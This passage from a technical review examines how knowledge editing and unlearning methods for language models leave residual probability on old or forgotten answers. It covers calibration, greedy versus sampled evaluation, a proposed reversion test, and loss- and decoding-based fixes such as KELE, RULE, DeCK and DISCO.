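ROME and IKE left both models underconfident, especially on paraphrases. According to Hasegawa and colleagues, the likely reason is that an editor stops once the new answer is clearly more probable than the others. They also note that when a correct token has too little probability, nucleus sampling can pick a wrong one, and that this risk grows with the length of the output. Greedy success therefore overstates how often a sampled answer will be right, but underconfidence doesn't show how much of the remaining probability belongs to the original answer.

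MEND instead left the chat version of Llama 3 overconfident. On paraphrases, the edited model was right 33% of the time but had an average confidence of 52%, so some of that confidence must have gone to wrong answers, possibly including original ones. The same probability can therefore correspond to different accuracy depending on the editor.

Poorly calibrated confidences can still rank edits well. If every confidence were 15 points too low, the order of the edits would stay the same, and a small test set would be enough to correct the numbers. Errors that vary from case to case are a bigger problem. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Qwen3-14B's answers with confidence between 40% and 50% were right 51% of the time on the original questions and 34% on the heavily altered ones. The average confidence was nearly the same in both cases, so no single correction would fix both.

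Long sequences of edits can also make confidence less informative about unedited facts. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence* (2026) measured a model's confidence as the log-odds between its remembered answer and the answer in a supplied passage. Among the most confident quarter of these decisions, the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2% after editing. A random weight change of the same size did far less damage. Margins measured after the first few edits may therefore be a poor guide after a thousand edits.

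### Ranking methods and ranking facts

The strongest evidence for greedy testing comes from research on unlearning. Reisizadeh and colleagues report that, on almost all their benchmarks, greedy decoding ranks methods in the same order as sampling does, whatever the temperature, top-p or number of draws. In their TOFU results at temperature 1, only one of the 21 pairs among seven unlearning methods, LoUK and BLUR-NPO, changes order as the number of draws rises from one to 128.

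A greedy test may be enough for a developer choosing between methods that differ this much, but it works less well for an operator who needs to rank facts to decide which edits to redo. With the NPO model, sampled responses leaked 62.4% of the time on the 19.0% of questions where greedy decoding had leaked, and 10.7% of the time on the rest.

These figures are enough to score greedy decoding as a predictor of whether a single draw will leak. One standard score is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen leaking draw has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half:

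$$\text{AUC} = P(S_{\text{leak}} > S_{\text{clean}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(S_{\text{leak}} = S_{\text{clean}})$$

Greedy decoding scores 0.74 here, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It is a useful predictor, but a coarse one, because it sorts questions into only two groups.

The Brier score measures the forecasts themselves. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast $f_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a leak and 0 otherwise, so lower is better:

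$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - y_i)^2$$

Forecasting a 100% chance of a leak where greedy decoding leaked and 0% elsewhere gives a Brier score of 0.158. Forecasting the average rate of 20.5% for every question is hardly worse, at 0.163. Using the observed leakage rates instead, 62.4% where greedy decoding leaked and 10.7% elsewhere, lowers the score to 0.122. Even someone who knew each question's exact leakage rate couldn't reach zero, because individual draws are random.

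### How to test it on edited models

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether probability margins predict reversion better than greedy success in edited models. Existing studies of edited models compare editors, group questions, or measure something other than reversion. The test, which would not be hard to run, would record each edit's margin and greedy result and count how often the edit later reverts.

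The tester would start with facts that the unedited model answers reliably, since a model can't revert to an answer it never gave. The model's confidence in these answers should range from low to almost certain. After each edit, the tester would record greedy success, the residual probability and the log-odds margin on the edit prompt and on, say, ten paraphrases. Greedy success needs to be measured on the same ten paraphrases for a fair comparison, because the share of successes can take eleven values and is a much stronger baseline than a single yes or no.

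Reversion has to be measured on other prompts. For each edit, the tester would write ten further wordings, including some that ask for longer text or need a step of reasoning, and sample perhaps 20 responses to each at a stated temperature and top-p. The tester would then count reversions by searching the responses for the original answer and its aliases, and would search for control names to estimate how many matches come from guessing. Testing 1,000 edits would require 200,000 short outputs. At the speed Reisizadeh and colleagues reported for their small model, generating them would take about 25 minutes, so computing time is not much of an obstacle.

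AUC can be computed directly, but the Brier score requires forecasts between 0 and 1. To produce them, the tester could fit a curve from margin to reversion rate on half of the edits, do the same for the greedy results, and score both on the other half. The split has to be by edit, because if draws from one edit landed in both halves, the curve could be fitted to that edit's own rate and then scored on the same edit.

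Two breakdowns would matter more than the overall score. The first covers only the edits that pass the greedy test on the edit prompt. The test gives all of these edits the same result, so its AUC is exactly 0.5, and any higher AUC for the margin reflects information the test doesn't provide. The second covers each editor separately. Pohl and colleagues found that likelihood comparisons seem to favour MEMIT, so in a pooled analysis a difference between editors could look like a difference between edits.

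*Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) offers a model for the design and a rough benchmark for the results. It tested a system that answers questions about medical images, using the entropy of the answer distribution (how widely the probability is spread) on one wording of a question to predict whether the answer would change on other wordings. The AUC was 0.823. Setting aside the fifth of cases with the highest entropy cut the rate of changed answers from 12.1% to 5.7% and the error rate from 8.6% to 3.3%. An operator could similarly redo the fifth of edits with the narrowest margins.

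For edited models, margins on paraphrases will probably predict reversion better than margins on the edit prompt. Editors optimise the edit prompt directly, so most margins there are already large, and the main unknown is how far the edit spreads to other wordings. Repeating the test after fine-tuning the edited models on ordinary text that still contains the old facts would show whether either margin still predicts reversion once the weights change. If only the paraphrase margins do, operators will have to write and score several wordings of every fact they edit, which is more work than one greedy check but much less than drawing thousands of samples.

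## Lowering the residual, and how far to lower it

Running the same editor for longer does little to widen a narrow margin, because the usual loss pushes the original answer down less and less as the residual shrinks. A developer can instead redo the edit with a separate loss term for the original answer, or keep the weights as they are and change how the system chooses words.

### Putting the old answer into the loss

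Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *KELE*, add such a term to the loss that guides ROME's search for a vector encoding the new answer, and leave the rest of ROME unchanged:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_e + \mathcal{L}_p + \lambda \mathcal{L}_a, \qquad \mathcal{L}_e = \max\left(0,\; D_o - D_{[k]}\right)$$

The injection loss $\mathcal{L}_p$ and the penalty $\lambda \mathcal{L}_a$ are the two terms of ROME's loss. The erasure loss $\mathcal{L}_e$ is new. It pushes the original answer's logit $D_o$ down with constant force, however small the answer's probability has become, and stops once $D_o$ reaches the $k$-th highest logit, $D_{[k]}$.

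Read literally, $k = 1$ would do nothing, because no logit exceeds the highest one. Zhang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 5 and report an effect at 1, so they probably count ranks from zero. In that case $k = 3$, the setting they list for both models, pushes the original answer down to fourth place, where it can still have some probability. If the new answer has probability 0.95, the original shares the remaining 0.05 with at least two other answers that rank above it, so it can have up to 0.017.

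KELE was tested on multi-step questions from MQuAKE. The table gives the percentage of questions for which each model gave the original answer and the percentage for which it gave the correct new one, both averaged over three prompt styles.

| Editor | LLaMA-2-7B, original | LLaMA-2-7B, correct | GPT-J, original | GPT-J, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 48.4 | 7.7 | 35.2 | 5.5 |
| ROME | 37.3 | 14.0 | 18.4 | 14.6 |
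| MEMIT | 33.8 | 17.1 | 27.4 | 9.1 |
| KELE | 27.4 | 19.0 | 13.3 | 16.4 |

ROME is the fairest baseline for KELE, which is ROME with an extra term. On LLaMA-2, KELE lowered the share of original answers by 9.8 percentage points and raised the share of correct answers by 5.0. On GPT-J, the changes were 5.1 and 1.8 points. Other wrong answers therefore replaced many of the original answers that KELE removed. Raising $k$ reduced the share of original answers further, but the share of correct answers levelled off or declined.

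One edit changed the child of the film director Satyajit Ray from Sandip Ray to Kisshomaru Ueshiba. Satyajit Ray created the fictional detective Feluda, and the test question was which country the child of Feluda's creator is a citizen of. GPT-J edited with ROME still answered India, as it had before the edit. GPT-J edited with KELE answered Japan, which is correct under the edit, and then added that Feluda is the most popular mystery novel in Japan.

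Preference training is another way to include the original answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method for training chat models, uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. If the new answer is the preferred one and the original the rejected one, the loss depends only on how far training has moved the log-odds margin $\ell$ from its starting value $\ell_0$:

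$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\big(\beta(\ell - \ell_0)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets the scale. For one-token answers, the loss pushes the new answer's logit up and the original's down equally, even if the original already has very little probability. *Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Adapted Direct Preference Optimization* (Rozner, Battash and colleagues, 2024) adapts DPO to editing, using the model's current answer as the rejected one.

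A wide margin doesn't guarantee a usable edit. If the new answer falls from 0.01 to 0.005 while the original falls from 0.60 to 0.0001, the log-odds margin grows by 8, yet the model almost never gives the new answer. An editor that uses this loss also needs something to keep the new answer's own probability high.

### Training against sampled replies

NPO, one of the unlearning methods in the TOFU tests, is essentially DPO without the preferred reply. It lowers the probability of the recorded answer to each question, but the model can still give the same fact in other words.

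Reisizadeh and colleagues designed an algorithm called RULE to find those other wordings. On TOFU, it starts from a model that has already gone through ordinary unlearning and draws 20 replies to each question the model should forget and 5 to each question it should still answer. A scoring model picks out the replies that imply the correct answer. RULE adds these replies to the texts to forget if the model should forget the question, and to the texts to retain if it should still answer it. It then trains the model on both sets for five epochs. RULE runs this cycle three times. The process took about two hours for a one-billion-parameter model, compared with ten minutes for the initial unlearning.

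With GradDiff as the underlying method, RULE cut leakage over 128 draws (leak@128) from 0.835 to 0.041. The score on retained facts rose slightly, from 0.364 to 0.397. (Another table in the study gives RULE a leak@128 of 0.83, but its figures match plain GradDiff so closely that the label is probably a mistake.)

RULE trained on the 400 test questions, and one scoring model both selected the leaks and graded the results. MUSE-News was a harder test because its training questions didn't overlap with the evaluation. There RULE started from a BLUR-NPO model and lowered leak@128 from 0.79 to 0.68, but leakage in a single draw rose from 0.12 to 0.15 and the score on retained material fell from 0.24 to 0.20.

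On TOFU, RULE's 0.041 is also far below the retrained model's 0.622, so RULE must have taught the model to avoid answers it would otherwise have guessed. In unlearning, that avoidance could be a clue to what someone removed, but it matters less in editing, where the old answer is wrong.

Partial model collapse (PMC), a related method in the same comparison, also trains on the model's own samples. It moves the model towards replies that a separate preference model scores highly, so it doesn't require the forgotten answer. Its leak@128 was 0.149, but its score on retained facts was only 0.235, compared with 0.369 for the original model.

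A developer could adapt RULE to editing by sampling replies to an edited question, searching them for the original answer, and pairing each reply that reverts to it with one that gives the new answer. Training on those pairs would cover variants such as "Mrs May" and replies that return to the old fact after a few sentences, both of which a loss on one edit prompt misses. The search would have to exclude harmless mentions of the original answer, or the model would learn to avoid saying that Boris Johnson succeeded Theresa May.

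### Concentrating the distribution

Scholten and colleagues reduce the randomness of the replies instead of targeting particular ones. They add the average entropy of the next-token distribution, $\bar{H}$, to an existing unlearning loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}} + \lambda_f\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}[\bar{H}] + \lambda_r\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}[\bar{H}], \qquad \lambda_f > 0,\; \lambda_r < 0$$

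The positive weight $\lambda_f$ makes the replies to forgotten questions nearly deterministic. The small negative weight $\lambda_r$ preserves variety elsewhere.

The entropy penalty does not depend on which answer is right. Gradient descent on the entropy $H$ at one position raises the logits of tokens with a probability above $e^{-H}$ and lowers the others. In the toy edit that threshold is 0.49, so the logit of "Boris", at 0.71, rises and that of "Theresa", at 0.26, falls. If the two probabilities were swapped, the same step would strengthen "Theresa", the old answer. The penalty therefore suits edits that already pass under greedy decoding.

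In tests on TOFU with Phi-1.5, a stronger penalty brought the variation in replies to forgotten questions close to zero. Replies about real authors and world facts, which were not part of the training, could be more varied than the plain NPO model's when $\lambda_r$ was negative enough.

Reisizadeh and colleagues object that the penalty works by making outputs less diverse, whereas good unlearning should remove only the sensitive answers and keep outputs diverse. They also found that it didn't stop the leaks. In their TOFU test, NPO with the penalty leaked in 24.6% of single draws and on 76.4% of questions within 128 draws, compared with 20.6% and 74.5% for NPO alone.

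Their result is weak evidence against the full method, because the loss they describe has no term to protect diversity on retained questions. Leakage rose from 24.6% with one draw to 76.4% with 128, which shows that the replies still varied a great deal. If the penalty had made them nearly deterministic, 128 draws would have leaked little more than one. The model also leaked on 25.2% of questions under greedy decoding, and concentrating the distribution around a leaked answer makes that leak more likely.

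### Contrasting edited and unedited predictions

Decoding methods can reduce the original answer's chance without further training. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding by Contrasting Knowledge*, present one for in-context editing, called DeCK. It runs the model twice at every step, once with the new fact in the prompt and once without. After a step that boosts tokens related to the new fact, it scores each candidate token $v$ by

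$$F(v) = \ln P_{\text{edit}}(v) - \gamma \ln P_{\text{orig}}(v)$$

and applies a softmax to the scores. It considers only tokens that have at least 1% of the leading token's probability in the edited prediction. Leaving the boost aside, the log-odds margin between the new and old answers becomes

$$\ell_{\text{DeCK}} = \ell_{\text{edit}} - \gamma\,\ell_{\text{orig}}$$

Before an edit, the old answer usually leads and $\ell_{\text{orig}}$ is negative, so subtracting it helps the new answer.

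Bi and colleagues developed DeCK after examining in-context edits that had failed. In one case, the prompt given to Llama-2-7B-chat contained the statement that the official language of France is English. The logit of "English" rose from 12.2 to 17.1, while that of "French" fell from 19.3 to 17.6. "French" still led by 0.516, so greedy decoding returned the old answer. With the study's value of $\gamma = 0.2$, the contrast shifts the difference toward "English" by a fifth of the original gap of 7.055, which puts "English" ahead by about 0.9. Greedy decoding would then return "English", but at temperature 1 "French" would still come up in 29% of the draws that gave either answer, compared with 63% without the contrast.

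Bi and colleagues describe such tiny gaps as typical of failed edits, but the other failed edit they show has a gap of 4.6. That edit placed London in Australia, and "Europe" remained about 100 times as likely as the new answer. The new answer had just under 1% of the highest probability, so DeCK would have discarded it without the initial boost.

DeCK raised the accuracy of an in-context editor, IKE, on MQuAKE's multi-step questions from 31.6% to 54.7% for Llama-3-8B and from 85.4% to 91.3% for Llama-2-7B. In those tests the system received the relevant edits directly. When it had to retrieve them from a store of all the edits, the gain for Llama-2-7B shrank to 1.7 percentage points. The method is also sensitive to $\gamma$. Llama-2-13B's accuracy was 63.8% without DeCK, 84.6% with $\gamma = 0.2$ and 48.5% with $\gamma = 0.5$. Running two predictions increased response time by about 60%.

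Sun and colleagues use probabilities instead of logarithms in their method, DISCO:

$$s(v) = P_{\text{edit}}(v) + \alpha\,\big[P_{\text{edit}}(v) - P_{\text{orig}}(v)\big]$$

With their setting of $\alpha = 1$, the original answer's score is zero or below if the edit at least halves its probability. Greedy decoding then won't select it, and a sampler that treats negative scores as zero can never draw it.

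DISCO also prevents the bracketed difference from raising the score of any token in the unedited model's answer or in the edit's target. Suppose an edit moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to London, and a user asks which country it is in. The correct answer is now England. Without these restrictions, the difference could raise the score of "France", the unedited model's answer, or "London", the edit's target and a plausible mistake right after the edit.

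On zsRE questions that take one step of reasoning, DISCO lowered the share of outdated tokens in Llama-2-7B's answers to 5.8%, from 8.2% with IKE. Exact matches with the correct answer rose from 10.9% to 33.5%. For GPT-J, outdated tokens fell only from 12.4% to 11.6%. DISCO also puts a paraphrase of the edit in the prompt, so the decoding rule may not account for all of the improvement.

Lowering the temperature or top-p is simpler, since it needs no second prediction. But it makes every reply more predictable, including stories and lists of ideas where users want variety, and it strengthens the old answer wherever that answer is still the most likely one. Scholten and colleagues limit the side effects by setting the temperature to zero only when the average probability of the model's top tokens passes a threshold. This works after entropy training, which raises that average on forgotten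 questions. Without such training, the average could easily stay below the threshold after a weak edit, because neither answer has a high probability.

### Decoders that favour what the model learned first

Some decoding methods have the opposite effect. Factuality decoding is meant to reduce false statements by amplifying what a model learned in training, but when an edit is made in context, that knowledge includes the outdated fact. In *Is Factuality Decoding a Free Lunch for LLMs?*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2024) combined four such methods with in-context edits to Llama 2, sampling at temperature 0.9 and a top-p of 0.95. All four lowered accuracy on MQuAKE.

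DoLa, which amplifies what later layers add to a prediction, cut the accuracy of plain in-context editing from 64.1% to 61.2% on the 7B model and from 58.8% to 32.7% on the 13B model. ITI, which shifts the activations of attention heads associated with truthful answers, lowered accuracy on the 7B model to 48.6%. ICD, which contrasts the model with a copy trained to hallucinate, caused the largest drop when added to MeLLo, an editor that splits a question into steps and checks each answer against stored edits. MeLLo's accuracy on the 7B model fell from 36.8% to 6.9%.

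DoLa's effect fits what Shi and colleagues found in an unedited model, where the original answer gained probability early in the high layers. But these accuracy figures don't distinguish a return to the original answer from other errors, and MeLLo's many steps give an altered decoder more chances to go wrong. Even so, a team that adds a factuality decoder should retest its edits.

### Damage to other answers

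An editor can achieve a low residual by making the new answer appear wrongly in answers to other questions, as EVOKE's tests of ROME showed. In Sun and colleagues' tests of GPT-J, the edit's target made up 25.8% of the tokens in IKE's answers to questions that had a different correct answer. DISCO reduced this to 13.8%, but it did more harm to answers to unrelated questions on CounterFact. For Llama-2-7B, only 9.8% of DISCO's answers to those unrelated questions exactly matched the unedited model's, compared with 17.8% of IKE's.

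Zhang and colleagues warn that lowering the old answer's probability for one subject may also lower it for subjects that share the same relation and for which the answer is still correct. On CounterFact, KELE-edited models preferred the correct object for neighbouring subjects about as often as ROME-edited ones (81.7% against 81.9% for LLaMA-2, and 76.4% against 76.0% for GPT-J). The erasure term therefore seems to add little damage, although this test would not detect a correct answer that lost probability but was still preferred.

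CounterFact doesn't test whether an editor preserves true statements about the past. After Boris Johnson replaced Theresa May, an edited model should have named Johnson as the current prime minister but still named May as prime minister in 2017. Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2023) introduced the ATOKE benchmark in *History Matters* to test this. They found that existing editors taught models the new fact but caused severe forgetting of the historical one. To address this, they edited in both facts together and trained the model on when each applies.

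Stronger suppression could make this problem worse. A loss that lowers the probability of "Theresa May" after every prompt about British prime ministers will also lower it when the question gives a date. Developers who add an erasure term should therefore include dated questions among the examples whose answers the model should retain.

### What a rational agent would keep

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, question whether the old answer should disappear. They treat editing as belief revision, which concerns how a rational agent should respond to new information. By their standard, an edited model should give each answer the probability that a Bayesian agent would assign after weighing the edit against everything it had already seen. Benchmarks usually treat an edit as certain, and edits come with no source to indicate how much to trust them.

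To test this, they trained an 83-million-parameter model from scratch on artificial sentences about a world with 100,000 true facts, adapted from Wikidata. The sentences sometimes contradicted one another, so the evidence for a fact was rarely unanimous. They then fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences. For a simple fact with $K$ possible answers, its probability for answer $o$ is

$$P(o \mid s, r) = \frac{1 + n_o}{K + N}$$

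where $n_o$ is the number of sentences that give answer $o$ for the subject $s$ and relation $r$, and $N$ is the number that give any answer. An edit counts as extra observations of the new answer. Hase and colleagues gave it a weight of either 1,000 observations or the smallest number that brought the new answer to at least 0.95.

Suppose there are ten possible answers, and only the old one has been observed, 20 times. Its probability starts at 21/30, or 0.70. An edit equivalent to 1,000 observations of the new answer lowers it to 21/1,030, or about 0.020. Raising the new answer's probability to 0.95 takes 550 observations and leaves the old one at 0.036. Stronger evidence can make the old answer's probability arbitrarily small, but not zero.

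The Bayesian model also updates facts that depend on the edited one. In the artificial world, a person's occupation depends partly on where they studied. One edit changed Grace Stone Coates's place of education to San Salvador University, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician.

Hase and colleagues made the edits by fine-tuning a small set of added weights and checked 5,000 cases. On the edit prompt, the edited model's answer always agreed with that of the Bayesian model, which was the rational target, and its probabilities were off by 0.05 on average. When an edit should have changed a dependent answer, the edited model got it right only 1% of the time, and the average error in its probabilities rose from 0.34 to 0.59.

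They caution that their model is too small to have basic logical skills, so a larger one might do better. They also gave the Bayesian model the correct dependencies between facts, which nobody has for real-world knowledge.

How strongly a model should believe the old answer is also a separate question from how often it should give that answer. Someone who is 96% sure that Johnson is prime minister names Johnson every time, perhaps with a word of doubt, rather than naming May in one conversation out of 25. Hase and colleagues note that a language model can express uncertainty either in its token probabilities or in its wording, and that it is unclear which one an editor should change. Sampling at temperature 1 turns uncertainty in the token probabilities into contradictory answers. Greedy decoding would avoid this without changing the probabilities.

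The rational target makes sense when the world has changed or the evidence is uncertain. Deleting private data has a different purpose. A person's home address may be true, and without new evidence against it a Bayesian agent would have no reason to stop believing it, but a single leak can still cause harm. The right comparison for deletion is a model that never saw the address, which would have almost no chance of producing it even over thousands of draws.
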